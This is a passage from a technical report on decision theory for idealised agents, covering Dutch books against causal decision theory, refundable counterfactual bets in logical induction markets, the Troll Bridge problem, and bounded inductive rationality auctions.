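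*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion. It describes a single choice in which causal decision theory recommends an option that loses money on average, then extends it to a Dutch book with several steps. In a case of this kind, a seller offers two closed boxes at $1 each, and the agent may buy at most one. The seller has put $3 in each box that she predicted the agent would not buy, and her predictions are right 75 per cent of the time. Whichever box the agent buys therefore contains the money only a quarter of the time and is worth 75 cents on average. But the agent treats the contents as fixed, and it knows that at least one box contains $3 because the seller cannot have predicted that it would buy both. It must therefore give at least one box an even chance or better of containing $3, which makes that box look worth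 at least $1.50. The agent buys it and loses 25 cents on average. The day before, it would pay 20 cents to avoid the offer if it could, although it could avoid the loss for nothing by not buying a box.

*A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) approaches the problem through the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, in which a person wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss and cannot remember any earlier waking. The paper gives a Dutch book against causal decision theorists who assign heads a probability of one third on waking. An older argument covers those who say one half. According to the paper, these agents can be exploited because causal decision theory lets the values of outcomes they know to be impossible influence their choices. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, nobody ever receives $11 or nothing, but the physical traders' prices of 10p and 1 + 10p are averages that include those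 payoffs.

The principle behind two-boxing can also be used to argue against two-boxing. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* reports the philosopher Arif Ahmed's argument that whatever supports the principle for single acts also supports it for sequences of acts. Demski's agent violates the principle for sequences, because it could know that refusing both of the bookmaker's offers would leave it $1 better off.

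### How much the bookmaker can take

The ticket is worth the probability of one-boxing times the gap between the two expectations, which is p × (10 − 10p) = 10p(1 − p) dollars. This is $2.50 at p = 0.5, about 10 cents at p = 0.01 and nothing at p = 0. An agent that is certain to two-box loses no money to the bookmaker. Its two expectations for two-boxing are both $1, and its conditional expectation for one-boxing is undefined.

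By the standards of logical induction, a bounded total loss is acceptable. If the agent one-boxes on day n with probability 1/n², starting on day 2, the tickets are worth less than $6 in total. If the probability is 1/n, their total value grows without bound. The Dutch book therefore counts against an agent that keeps experimenting fairly often, but it counts little against one that quickly settles into two-boxing, and it is this second agent that ends up with $1 a day.

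The bookmaker's profit also comes from how the agent chooses, so traders inside the market cannot copy it. The ticket's payout depends only on what the agent does and what it receives, so at accurate prices the ticket costs $2.50 until the agent acts. Only the agent treats the ticket as worthless, when it compares its options by counterfactual expectation, and traders cannot buy at that valuation.

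### A predictor that pays only for experiments

Eisenstat once defended the persisting belief as perfectly reasonable. An agent with physical-causation beliefs never one-boxes for the day's payoff, so every $10 it has received came from an experiment. It has no evidence about what would happen if it one-boxed for the money, and it may think that the predictor fills the large box only for experiments.

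If that were true, learning from experiments would be costly. Suppose an agent chooses the action with the highest average payoff and has received $10 from each of ten experiments with one-boxing. It then starts one-boxing to earn money rather than to experiment, and receives nothing. Its average for one-boxing takes 90 days to fall to $1, and by then it has missed out on $90 it could have earned by two-boxing.

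Demski accepts that no agent could learn the truth in such a world, because the evidence it needs would come only from a choice it never makes. But he does not think this justifies a learning rule that can favor physical causation forever. An agent in the five-and-ten problem could equally believe that the $10 bill is worth $10 only when it takes the bill as an experiment, and a rule that protects the suspicious belief in Newcomb's problem would protect this one too. Demski wants the agent to learn what the bill is worth by taking it.

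He leaves open whether a rule that learns to one-box would behave badly with a predictor that actually rewards only experiments. A stricter theory might not let an agent take that possibility seriously, and then a permissive agent that happened to start with the right belief would do better. Eisenstat later agreed with the Dutch book argument, and Demski thinks the two now hold much the same view.

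### Bookmakers as part of the world

The Dutch book assumes that a bookmaker can add bets to a situation without changing anything else about it. In the comments, Kosoy asked why an agent should care about losing to imaginary traders if its environment doesn't allow such trades. She thinks standards for belief should come from what helps an agent achieve its goals. Demski granted that this was a weakness, but replied that Dutch book reasoning keeps producing principles that are attractive for other reasons.

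The commenter who raised the pricing objection also found the Dutch book against causal decision theory less than decisive, because it is unclear where the bookmaker stands when the agent is part of the world it reasons about. The commenter suspected that any boundary between such an agent and its world is only an approximation, in which case no theory of counterfactuals could fully respect the agent's place in the world. Demski called this position sensible and compared it to Garrabrant's, which he describes as reserving probability for things the agent's choice cannot affect and using a different concept for the consequences of actions. Demski doesn't claim that his Dutch book should be very compelling on its own. He thinks that ordinary probabilistic reasoning, suitably generalised, can handle the consequences of actions without giving up so many assumptions. The commenter later added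 that markets are among the methods that need a time when everything is over, so that someone can look back and assign credit. Such methods rely on a point after the world's history instead of a point outside the world, and the commenter expected them to work badly for an agent inside it.

Another argument against the agent's present decision rule does not involve a bookmaker. If the agent can rewrite its rule before the predictor studies it for tomorrow's boxes, the rewriting will cause the prediction. Even an agent that believes only in physical causation would then expect $10 a day from a rule that one-boxes and $1 a day from its present rule, so it would choose to replace that rule. Demski says that an agent using permissive causal decision theory should certainly modify itself if it might face such problems. He expects a better theory to be more stable in this respect, though he has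 not proved it, and suggests looking for one through further axioms for counterfactual claims or bets that lapse when the agent takes a different action.

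## Refunded bets and the Troll Bridge problem

In the repeated Newcomb's problem, the logical traders merely broke even because the share in the untaken action moved against them after every choice. If the market cancels bets on the untaken action and returns the stakes, the traders make money whatever the agent does. Demski would like an agent to learn from these refunded bets. But the usual way of building them lets a proof override everything the agent has learned from experience, and in the Troll Bridge problem this stops the agent from crossing a safe bridge.

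### What refunds do for the logical traders

Let *p* again be the price of "the agent one-boxes today". Suppose the physical traders still offer $10*p* for a bet on the payoff of one-boxing and $(1 + 10*p*) for a bet on the payoff of two-boxing. A logical trader buys *a* one-box bets and sells *b* two-box bets.

If the agent one-boxes, it receives $10, so the trader gains 10(1 − p) · a dollars and the market refunds the two-box bets. If the agent two-boxes, it receives $1. The trader sold the two-box bets for 1 + 10p dollars each, so the trader gains 10p · b dollars and the market refunds the one-box bets. The table compares the two payout rules for p = 0.2 and one bet of each kind.

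| Payout rule | Agent one-boxes (1 day in 5) | Agent two-boxes (4 days in 5) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both shares stay on the market | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Market refunds bets on the untaken action | +$8 | +$2 | +$3.20 |

The physical traders have no good reason to keep offering these prices. Bets are refunded unless the agent takes the action, and both groups expect the same payoff if it does. Refunds therefore keep the disagreement about the untaken action out of the prices that guide the agent, though they don't prove the physical traders wrong about that action. The prices move towards $10 and $1, and the agent one-boxes.

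The correction works only if the agent takes both actions often enough. At accurate prices, each bet earns the logical trader 10p(1 − p) dollars on average, the same as the bookmaker's ticket was worth. If the agent one-boxes on day n with probability 1/n², starting on day 2, one bet of each kind per day earns about $11 in total, however long the trader continues. Another trader who is rich enough could lose that much and keep the prices wrong, as in the five-and-ten problem.

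Demski answers in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that a lasting disagreement about an action makes the action worth testing. He claims, but has not proved, that a sufficiently patient agent that isn't worried about traps will test it infinitely often, and that the values will therefore converge.

### A bridge that is safe if arithmetic is consistent

*Troll Bridge* describes a decision problem based on results by Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge or take a route through a stream, which earns nothing. Crossing the bridge earns $10 unless PA is inconsistent, in which case a troll destroys the bridge and the agent loses $10. The troll is meant to punish agents that cross "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic.

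The agent decides by searching for proofs in PA. If it can prove that crossing pays $10, it crosses. Failing that, it takes the stream if it can prove that the stream pays $10, and crosses if it can prove that crossing pays $0. Otherwise it takes the stream.

These rules already guard against the five-and-ten error. If PA proved that the agent does not cross, it would also prove "if the agent crosses, it gains $10", because a conditional with a false "if" clause is true. The agent would then cross, so the rules work like the chicken rule.

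The argument against crossing uses Löb's theorem:

If PA proves "if PA proves S, then S", then PA proves S.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose PA proves "if PA proves S, then S", and add "not S" to PA as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves that PA does not prove S. It therefore proves its own consistency, because PA with "not S" added is inconsistent only if PA proves S. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged theory is inconsistent, so PA proves S.

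Now let S be "if the agent crosses, it loses $10". The argument runs as follows.

1. Assume that PA proves S.
2. Assume also that the agent crosses.
3. According to its rules, the agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing pays $10 or that crossing pays $0.
4. Either result conflicts with S about what crossing pays, so PA proves that the agent does not cross.
5. PA then also proves "if the agent crosses, it gains $10". The agent's first rule makes it cross when such a proof exists, and PA can verify both the proof and the rule. So PA proves that the agent crosses.
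6. PA has now proved both that the agent crosses and that it does not, so PA is inconsistent.
7. The troll therefore destroys the bridge, and the agent loses $10.
8. Steps 2 to 7 show that if the agent crosses, it loses $10. This is S, so if PA proves S, then S.
9. PA can carry out all of this reasoning, so it proves "if PA proves S, then S". By Löb's theorem, PA proves S.

The agent finds the proof of S and a proof that the stream pays $0. If PA is consistent, it finds no proof of anything better, so it takes the stream.

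The original post applies Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses. A commenter pointed out that this is not valid in general. Applying the theorem to the whole of S, as above, avoids the problem.

The troll is essential to the argument. Without it, the same reasoning can't prove, for example, that crossing implies 1 = 2. If PA proves this implication and the agent crosses, then PA proves 1 = 2, but it doesn't follow that 1 equals 2, so Löb's theorem does not apply. With the troll, an inconsistency in PA leads to an actual loss of $10, which is what S claims.

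### Whether the agent has made a mistake

Demski objects to this agent's certainty that the bridge would collapse if it crossed. The agent reasons as if it could make arithmetic inconsistent by crossing. He does not object to its refusal to cross. The bridge is safe only if PA is consistent, and an agent that acts on proofs in PA cannot know that.

One commenter thought the reasoning was sane. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that its logic is consistent. Only an inconsistent logic can prove its own consistency, so the bridge would collapse and the agent should not cross.

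Demski replied with an example from chess. A player sees that moving the queen into danger would force checkmate in four moves. The player decides against it, reasoning that only poor players put their queens in danger and that a poor player would bungle the next moves. It is reasonable to distrust queen sacrifices in general, but it is a mistake to reject this one by assuming that whoever makes it will then play badly, because the move looks bad only under that assumption. Demski accepts that the proof-searching agent may have a better excuse than the chess player, since it never takes a risk it cannot prove safe.

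Another commenter noted that the argument above depends on the agent's last rule, and fails if that rule is to cross when the agent finds no useful proof. Demski fixes this by making the troll also destroy the bridge when the agent crosses under that rule. The agent then no longer reasons as if it controlled PA, but it still rejects crossing because of a circular argument about its own foolishness.

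He also compares the problem to the smoking lesion, a standard objection to evidential decision theory. In it, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. An evidential agent may refuse to smoke because smoking would be a sign of the lesion. In Troll Bridge, an inconsistent logic takes the place of the lesion. The agents in both problems evaluate an action by adding it to what they know and working out what follows, as though they had observed themselves taking it.

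### Agents that weigh risks

The argument also works against an agent that uses probabilities, if it assigns probability zero to anything it can refute, even though such an agent should be able to accept a small risk. If it thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the bridge will collapse, crossing is worth 0.99 × $10 − 0.01 × $10 = $9.80.

This agent takes the action with the higher conditional expectation, except that it crosses if its probability of crossing is zero. If the agent crosses because of this exception, the troll destroys the bridge. Suppose the agent can prove S. It is then certain that crossing would cost $10, so it prefers the stream and would cross only because of the exception, in which case the troll would destroy the bridge. So a proof of S would make S true, and by Löb's theorem the agent can prove S.

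The size of the loss hardly matters. The agent would refuse to cross even if a collapse cost only a ten-thousandth of a cent, because it is certain that the bridge would collapse if it crossed, and so it does not weigh the loss against a possible $10.

The probabilistic argument assumes that the agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, but Demski says that eventually finding and accepting the relevant proof is enough. A commenter objected that Löb's theorem does not apply to a search that can find only finitely many proofs. Demski replied that a version of the theorem holds for bounded searches, with some further assumptions, and cited a paper by Andrew Critch.

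*Troll Bridge* also describes an agent that uses conditional expectations from a logical inductor and occasionally experiments. In this version, the troll destroys the bridge during experiments as well as when PA is inconsistent. The agent may cross for a long time, receiving $10 each day, and still stop once it finds the proof. After that, it crosses only as an experiment, and the bridge collapses every time, which seems to confirm the proof. The post omits the full argument for this case.

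A learner that does no logical reasoning can also get stuck if the troll punishes experiments, but only if it starts out pessimistic. If it initially expects crossing to be worthwhile, it crosses for that reason, receives $10 and keeps crossing. Demski therefore does not count this as a true Troll Bridge problem. He requires the problem to defeat the agent whatever its starting beliefs, but also to leave the agent a way to succeed. A troll that punished every crossing by an agent with no record of earlier successes would meet the first condition but not the second, because no agent could ever make a first successful crossing.

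### How a proof changes a conditional price

With ordinary conditional bets, a market in sentences cannot ignore the proof. Suppose "the agent crosses" costs 50 cents, "the agent crosses and gains $10" costs 49 cents, and "the agent crosses and loses $10" costs 1 cent. The conditional expectation of crossing is

(0.49 × $10 − 0.01 × $10) / 0.50 = $9.60.

The deductive process then lists S. "The agent crosses and gains $10" is now refutable, so its share becomes worthless. Any trader can sell it for 49 cents without risk, and its price falls to zero. The price of "the agent crosses and loses $10" rises to 50 cents, the same as the price of "the agent crosses". The conditional expectation is now

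(0 × $10 − 0.50 × $10) / 0.50 = −$10.

The result would be the same at any positive price for "the agent crosses". Traders can make this correction without waiting to see whether the agent crosses, because a share in the refuted sentence is worthless either way. A thousand earlier crossings that each paid $10 would not change the result, because past crossings cannot outweigh a proof about today's.

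### A contract that traders cannot take apart

Demski wants a conditional bet whose price does not have to follow such a proof. The standard bet combines a share of "A and B" with some shares of "not B", which traders can also buy and sell separately. In the comments on *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he suggests selling the combination as one inseparable contract. It pays $1 if A and B are both true and nothing if only B is true. If B is false, it refunds the purchase price.

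Suppose a contract on "the agent loses $10", conditional on crossing, costs 2 cents when the deductive process lists S. A trader that relies on the proof buys 1,000 contracts for $20. If the agent crosses and the bridge collapses, the trader gains $980. If the agent crosses safely, the trader loses its $20 to traders that ignored the proof. If the agent takes the stream, the trader gets its $20 back, so it can profit from the proof only if the agent crosses. Demski hopes that the price can stay low if crossing has never led to a bad result.

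He admits that this "sounds like a huge hack". It also has a gap, because a trader that cannot take the contract apart can still copy it with ordinary shares. After the proof, the trader buys one contract for 2 cents, sells a share of "the agent crosses and loses $10" for 50 cents, and sells 0.02 shares of "the agent does not cross" for 1 cent. The trader keeps the 49-cent difference, because the contract always pays exactly what the trader owes on the shares.

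| Outcome | Contract pays | Trader owes on the shares | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent does not cross | $0.02 | $0.02 | $0.49 |
| Agent crosses and loses $10 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $0.49 |
| Agent crosses and gains $10 | $0.00 | $0.00 | $0.49 |

This is the usual Dutch book argument for the ratio formula, P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B). The trader can repeat the trade every day that the gap remains, even if the agent never crosses. The trader's purchases push the contract's price up to $1, the price given by the ratio formula.

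The 2016 credit rule would have the same effect even without this trade. Once the deductive process has listed S, a trader who buys the contract on losing $10 cannot lose money on it in any plausible world, so the rule does not limit how many of these contracts a trader can buy. Anyone selling them would eventually run out of credit.

A working version would therefore need more than an indivisible contract. It might give traders a separate account for contracts, require them to pay in cash, and bar them from adding money earned on ordinary shares. A trader's influence on the contract's price would then grow only when the agent took the action and the trader was right about the result. Nobody has shown that such a market would keep the useful properties of a logical inductor.

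Demski thinks someone may already have worked out refundable contracts for logical induction, but he, Garrabrant and Eisenstat could not quickly reconstruct them. He suspects those contracts would have responded to proofs anyway. Later commenters asked what had happened to the proposal. One claimed to have a fairly simple theory of logical counterfactuals under which an agent crosses the bridge and avoids the Dutch book, and offered to write it up, but the theory did not cover learning. No full construction seems to have appeared since 2021.

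### What the contract would cost

Philosophers have questioned the ratio formula before, mainly because it gives no answer when P(B) is zero. According to Demski, they generally still accept it whenever P(B) is positive. He would reject it even then, because a proof of "if B, then A" would no longer guarantee that A has probability 1 given B. He calls this a more radical departure than usual.

The agent would probably also need to keep the chicken rule. If the agent is certain not to take an action, every contract on that action ends in a refund, so the prices of those contracts carry no information. Basic counterfactual shares, which are never refunded, don't have this problem.

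There is a further drawback in the five-and-ten problem. A contract that can be unaffected by a proof about the bridge can also be unaffected by the proof that Eisenstat suggested for correcting the rich trader's price. The agent would again have to take the $10 bill to learn what it is worth. The repair to Demski's argument about the procrastination paradox would also fail, because it too relied on a short proof.

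Demski also considers another solution, in which the agent's beliefs follow logic only loosely. This can happen to block the argument, but he finds it unprincipled. Following logic more closely would spare the agent small losses on its bets, and the only reason not to do so would be that the agent would then fail to cross the bridge.

### Agreement in practice but not by definition

Demski uses a Dutch book argument to argue that counterfactual values should equal conditional expectations. But the Troll Bridge problem suggests that agents should not calculate one from the other. He reconciles these claims by requiring the values and expectations to agree in real situations while allowing them to differ in hypothetical ones.

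The argument against crossing fails if the agent compares contract prices instead of ratios. Suppose PA proves S and the agent crosses. It might have crossed because of the chicken rule, or because the contract prices gave crossing a higher value. In the second case, crossing does not show that PA is inconsistent, so the troll may leave the bridge alone. The argument therefore does not establish "if PA proves S, then S", and Löb's theorem does not apply.

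Without Löb's theorem, there is no reason to expect a proof of S. The conditional expectation of crossing can then stay near $10, matching the contract prices. The agent crosses and receives $10, and a bookmaker has no difference between the two values to exploit. The values would differ only if PA proved S. The argument depends on such a proof being possible, but PA need never prove S.

The contract's price must be free to differ from the ratio in that hypothetical case. If PA could prove that traders would bring the two into line, it could also prove that only the chicken rule would make the agent cross, and the argument would work again. The trade that earns 49 cents is therefore a problem for the proposal even if the price and the ratio never differ in the actual market.

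Basic counterfactual shares also let the agent cross, because their prices need not follow S. But under permissive causal decision theory, an agent in Newcomb's problem can keep believing in physical causation. Demski therefore looks for a restrictive counterfactual decision theory, whose constraints make counterfactual values approach conditional expectations when feedback is good, without making the two equal at all times. Further axioms or the refunded contract might achieve this.

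A commenter on *Troll Bridge* was uneasy about an agent that could prove that crossing costs $10 and still expect a better outcome. The agent seemed to be ignoring conclusive evidence, and the commenter wondered what else it might ignore. Demski replied that this was exactly the sacrifice he was making. He wants counterfactual values to match what happens when the agent takes the action, which the agent can check by crossing many similar bridges. He added that such an agent would never see the troublesome proof.

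### A troll that tests the new system

The main objection, from a commenter on Demski's essay, is that the troll can change its test. Suppose some system X produces the agent's counterfactual values, and the troll destroys the bridge if the agent crosses and X is inconsistent. Now assume that X proves crossing loses $10 and that the agent crosses anyway. Since the agent acts on X's results, X must also have proved that crossing pays more. X is therefore inconsistent, so the troll destroys the bridge. If X can carry out this reasoning and satisfies Löb's theorem, it proves that crossing loses $10, and the agent refuses to cross.

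Using a separate system X for counterfactuals does not solve this, because X still determines what the agent does and can reason about that. The commenter added that if X avoids the argument by lacking some rule of inference that PA has, one could remove that rule from the agent's ordinary logic instead of using two systems.

Demski replies that X should be very weak. Counterfactual values may have to violate logic, so few rules should constrain them. In particular, a proof of "if B, then A" should not force the counterfactual value of A given B to be 1. The troll's argument then fails whatever the troll tests, because the agent can still expect to gain from crossing. This also answers the suggestion that one system would be enough, since the agent can keep its full logic for ordinary sentences and limit only how proofs affect its choices.

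However, a weak system may learn the rules that its designer left out, which Demski accepts is a serious concern. A version of logical induction with no built-in logic does not seem to have a Troll Bridge problem at first, but it would acquire one if it came to believe strongly in a logic like that of PA. The same could happen under his proposal if the wrong traders started with most of the money. He says he has only made it permissible for a rational agent to cross. If the argument against crossing is irrational, a theory should rule it out, and he has no proposal for how.

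He replies differently to a troll that destroys the bridge whenever an agent crosses because its counterfactual values differ from its conditional expectations. That troll punishes everyone who doesn't decide by conditional expectation, and agents who do decide that way never cross. Nobody can win, so refusing to cross is sensible. This reply does not cover the troll that tests X, because an agent can succeed against that troll if X is consistent. The agent would gain $10 by crossing, but X's argument prevents it from doing so.

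Demski also hopes that a theorem about learning would rule out many such cases at once. In Troll Bridge, the agent never learns what usually happens when it crosses, because it stops crossing. A guarantee that it keeps testing its options would prevent this. But an agent sees no value in a test if it is certain of the result, so the guarantee would require the agent to stay uncertain about an option's value even after a proof. It would also require that the troll not punish every test.

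### Whether a good learner should refuse to cross

The commenter also questioned whether learning could help. Nobody can point to a faulty step in the Troll Bridge argument, and more observations would not reveal one. A good learner picks up the kinds of reasoning people consider sound, so it should eventually accept this argument too. If some starting distribution of money leads to the right answer, there should be a reason why that answer is right, and people could use that reason to work out how to think about the bridge without any learning.

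Demski answered that the argument goes wrong when it moves from "it is not the case that the agent crosses and gains $10" to "if the agent crossed, it would not gain $10". The first statement is true whenever the agent doesn't cross, so it doesn't show what would happen if the agent did. He also noted that some versions of causal decision theory cross the bridge, and that this alone does not make them wrong.

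The commenter was not satisfied, because the argument about X treats every "if" as a counterfactual from the start and never makes that move. Causal decision theory also depends on a good method for finding counterfactual values. It can give the right answer here if someone supplies the right values, but that doesn't explain how an agent would find them.

Demski's example of a suitable starting belief is that crossing pays $10 and not crossing pays nothing. An agent with this belief crosses, and its experience confirms the belief. The commenter compared it with an agent that starts out certain that crossing costs $10. That agent never crosses, and the commenter argued that it is also right, since the bridge would collapse if it did. On this view, the optimistic agent's designer put the answer into its starting beliefs, so the agent did not work out for itself how to handle the troll.

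The pessimistic agent is wrong if the troll only checks whether PA is consistent, because the bridge would hold. The agent is right if the troll punishes any crossing made for a bad reason, because it would cross only by accident or as an experiment. Two agents could face this second troll with opposite beliefs about the bridge, and each would be right about what would happen if it crossed.

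## Other ways to learn the value of actions

A refunded bet rewards a trader only for being right about an action that the agent takes. Four other designs differ in who earns money, for what, and when. Two are markets in sentences, bounded inductive rationality uses an auction among programs that recommend actions, and infra-Bayesian learning has no market.

| Design | Who gains or loses | For what | When |
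|---|---|---|---|
| A list of prices for each action | Traders | Predictions for the action that the agent takes | When the deductive process settles the sentences |
| Counterfactual induction | Traders | Judging how hard a claim is to refute under a supposition | When a theorem prover reports proof lengths |
| Bounded inductive rationality | Programs that recommend actions | Rewards compared with what they promised | When the agent follows the recommendation |
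| Infra-Bayesian learning | Nobody | Observations count for or against hypotheses | After each observation |

### A list of prices for each action

In *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, Benson-Tilsen considers a series of agents that each make one choice. Traders receive a possible action of the current agent as an extra input. They return a separate order for each action, and the market maker turns the orders for each action into a list of prices. The agent uses each list to estimate the utility of the matching action and takes the action with the highest estimate.

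Only the orders for the chosen action affect a trader's later allowance. The other orders neither gain nor lose money, as if the market had refunded them. In the repeated Newcomb's problem, a trader that values one-boxing at 10p dollars therefore loses money when the agent one-boxes, while a trader that values it at $10 makes money.

The design assumes that traders who predict well for the actions the agent takes also predict well for the actions it doesn't take. In the five-and-ten problem, one trader might predict that each bill pays its face value, and another that the $5 bill pays $5 and the $10 bill pays nothing. Their records are identical as long as the agent takes the $5 bill. If the agent sometimes took the $10 bill, the second trader's error would show, but that wouldn't expose a trader that predicts zero for whichever bill it expects the agent to leave. If that trader is rich enough,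 its predictions also make the agent leave that bill. Benson-Tilsen expects the design to make errors of this kind and offers it as a baseline.

### Pricing what follows from a false supposition

*Counterfactual Induction* settles bets about untaken actions by the length of proofs. A logical inductor can learn that an action will never happen long before anyone proves that it won't. The price of a bet on that action then falls so low that traders can distort probabilities conditional on it while spending very little. The post also argues that people reason about a supposition by imagining it and considering what follows, not by dividing probabilities. Its example is the question of how a shock to Estonia's lumber supply would affect pencil prices.

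Let L(A) be the length of the shortest derivation of a contradiction from a supposition A, and L(A, φ) the length of the shortest one from A together with φ. In simplified form, the value of φ under A has the ceiling

V_A(φ) ≤ L(A, φ) / L(A).

Suppose that deriving a contradiction from "the agent takes the $10" requires a million symbols, because it means tracing the agent's whole program. Adding "it does not receive $10" gives a contradiction in 1,000 symbols, because the payoff is by definition the value of the bill. Under the supposition, the added sentence is worth at most 0.001, so "it receives $10" is worth at least 0.999, a sensible result even though the supposition is false. But if proving that the agent leaves the $10 took only 1,200 symbols, the limit of 0.001 would rise to 1,000/1,200, or about 0.83, which barely constrains the payoff.

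The ratio can't serve as the value itself. If φ has nothing to do with A, adding either φ or its negation may shorten nothing, so both ratios equal 1 and add up to 2. The post therefore allows any values below the ceilings that obey four further rules:

- The value of a sentence and the value of its negation add up to 1.
- Sentences that are equivalent under A by propositional logic have the same value.
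- A itself has value 1.
- The value of "φ or ψ" is at most the sum of the values of φ and ψ.

The last rule reflects proof by cases, in which refutations of φ and ψ combine into a refutation of "φ or ψ". Ordinary probability is stricter, since it requires equality when φ and ψ are mutually exclusive.

This looser notion, which the post calls a valuation, is necessary. Take four events of which exactly one happens, and suppose that every group of one, two or three events has value 1/2. A trader sells one share in each of the four claims that leave out one event, such as "the first, second or third event happens". Under any probability distribution, the four prices add up to $3, because each event belongs to three of the claims. The shares are worth only $2, so the trader always gains $1. A valuation can instead price each claim at 50 cents, which removes the profit.

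The author showed that the ceiling and the first three rules are compatible, but not that the rule for "or" can always be added. The post also doesn't prove anything about how an agent would choose using these prices. In Newcomb's problem, the prices should favour one-boxing if a short proof connects the agent's action to the prediction, for example because the predictor runs a copy of the agent's program. The agent would get this from the description of the problem rather than from earlier payoffs. A short proof that crossing a bridge loses $10 would affect the prices just as much, so the design has no obvious defence against the Troll Bridge argument.

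### Programs that promise a reward

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) does not define what reward an agent would have received for actions it did not take. Each day the agent chooses one option from a finite list and receives a reward between 0 and 1.

The agent also announces an estimate of its reward. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option and states a reward for it, called its promise. The agent tests a hypothesis on a day when it takes the recommended option and counts the result towards the hypothesis's record. The theory sets two conditions:

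- **No overestimation.** In the long run, the agent's average estimate must not exceed its average reward.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate on infinitely many days, the agent must have evidence against it. On the days of its tests, the total of (reward − promise) must fall without limit, as measured on the days when the agent rejects it.

An agent that meets both conditions for a class of hypotheses is a boundedly rational inductive agent for that class.

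In the five-and-ten problem, $10 can count as a reward of 1 and $5 as 0.5. An agent that always takes the $5 cannot keep its average estimate above 0.5. The hypothesis "take the $10, promise 1" promises more, so the agent has to test it. Every test yields the promised 1, so the hypothesis's record never falls below zero and the agent can reject it only finitely often. After the last rejection, the agent's estimate must be 1 every day, and to avoid overestimation it has to take the $10 on nearly all of those days.

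In a market, a pessimistic trader can bet against an optimistic one and cancel the effect of its orders, which is how the rich trader kept the $10 bill's price near zero. Here, a hypothesis can only recommend an option and promise a reward, so a pessimistic hypothesis about the $10 bill cannot stop the agent from testing an optimistic one.

Promises also make it fair to compare hypotheses tested on different days. Suppose the agent picks a number from a daily list and receives that number as its reward. It tests the rule "take the largest" on the list 0.1 and 0.4, and a worse rule on the list 0.6 and 0.9. The worse rule picks 0.6 and appears better, because the good rule could get only 0.4 from its list. But the good rule can promise 0.4 on the first list and 0.9 on the second, and the agent will receive the promised reward whenever it tests that rule.

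### The auction and its guarantees

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with a daily auction. Each hypothesis bids its promise, or all its money if it has less. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and collects the reward. Every hypothesis also receives an allowance, for example 1/(n · i²) for hypothesis i on day n. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, so one that keeps losing auctions eventually saves enough to win one.

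The agent's total overestimation cannot exceed the total allowance. With the example formula, the allowance adds up to about 12 after 1,000 days, so the agent overestimates by at most about 0.012 a day on average.

The example formula also makes learning very slow. Suppose the first hypothesis on the list recommends the $5 bill and promises 0.5. A hypothesis that recommends the $10 bill needs more than 0.5 to outbid it. It has enough after 4 days if it is second on the list, 51 days if it is third, and about 3 × 10²¹ days if it is tenth. An allowance of 1/(√n · i²) also meets the theory's requirements and cuts the tenth hypothesis's wait to about 660 days, but it raises the limit on average overestimation over the first 1,000 days from 0.012 to about 0.1.

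The agent needs more computing time than the hypotheses, but only slightly more. Otherwise a hypothesis could calculate the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would then never test that hypothesis, which would violate coverage.

Two theorems describe the agent's rewards. The first says that if one option guarantees at least some amount each day, and an efficient program can identify the option and the amount, the agent's long-run average reward is at least the average guaranteed amount. The second covers payoffs that are fixed by calculation but look random to anything with the agent's computing power. For example, if an option pays the value of a distant binary digit of pi, and nobody can predict such digits efficiently, the agent learns to value the option at 0.5. It therefore chooses the option over a sure payment of 0.4, but not over a sure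 payment of 0.6.

Another theorem covers two such agents that play the same game every day, each considering only that day's reward. Their behaviour can come arbitrarily close to any pattern that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself with a fixed action. In the twins' game from the start of this report, defection guarantees $1, so mutual cooperation at $3 each qualifies. A pattern of 99 per cent mutual defection and 1 per cent mutual cooperation also qualifies, because it pays each player an average of $1.02, so the theorem can't be used to predict how often the agents will cooperate.

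### One-boxing, and a predictor that misses the tests

With a perfect predictor, one-boxing guarantees $10. By the theorem on guaranteed payoffs, the agent's average reward approaches $10, so the share of days on which it two-boxes approaches zero. A hypothesis that recommends two-boxing and promises $11 occasionally wins an auction, but it receives only $1 and loses most of its money. After each day of one-boxing, traders who reason from physical causation could claim that two-boxing would have paid $11, but in this theory the claim has no payoff and doesn't affect anyone's money.

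Oesterheld and colleagues use a variant of Newcomb's problem to explain why they don't ask the agent to minimise regret, the gap between its reward and what the best fixed option would have paid. Let p be the probability that the agent takes the first of two options. The first pays 0.25 + p/2, and the second pays p/4 more. An agent that always takes the first option earns 0.75 but has a regret of 0.25, because the second would have paid 1. Minimising regret means always taking the second option, which leaves no regret but earns only 0.25, the lowest possible reward.

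The paper's own agent can fall into the same trap if the predictor does not foresee the agent's tests. A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows this. Let p be the agent's long-run rate of taking the first option. An agent with p near 1 gets an average reward of about 0.75, while a hypothesis that recommends the second option and promises 0.95 receives nearly 1 in every test. Coverage forces the agent to accept that hypothesis, so p cannot stay near 1. At any steady rate p, the second option yields p²/4 more than the agent's average, so the agent can settle only at p = 0, where its reward is 0.25. Removing the values of untaken actions therefore does not solve Garrabrant's problem of unforeseen experiments.

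Another drawback of coverage is that the agent must keep testing any hypothesis that promises more reward than the agent estimates, until the record counts against it, even if the hypothesis recommends pressing a button that destroys the world. Only the current day's reward counts in the theory, so the agent has no reason to avoid such traps.

### Hypotheses that leave gaps

An agent may also face an environment that none of its hypotheses fully describes. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who play a game and each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that does well against every strategy in the class may itself lie outside the class. If Bob uses such a strategy, Alice is learning about an opponent that none of her hypotheses fully describes.

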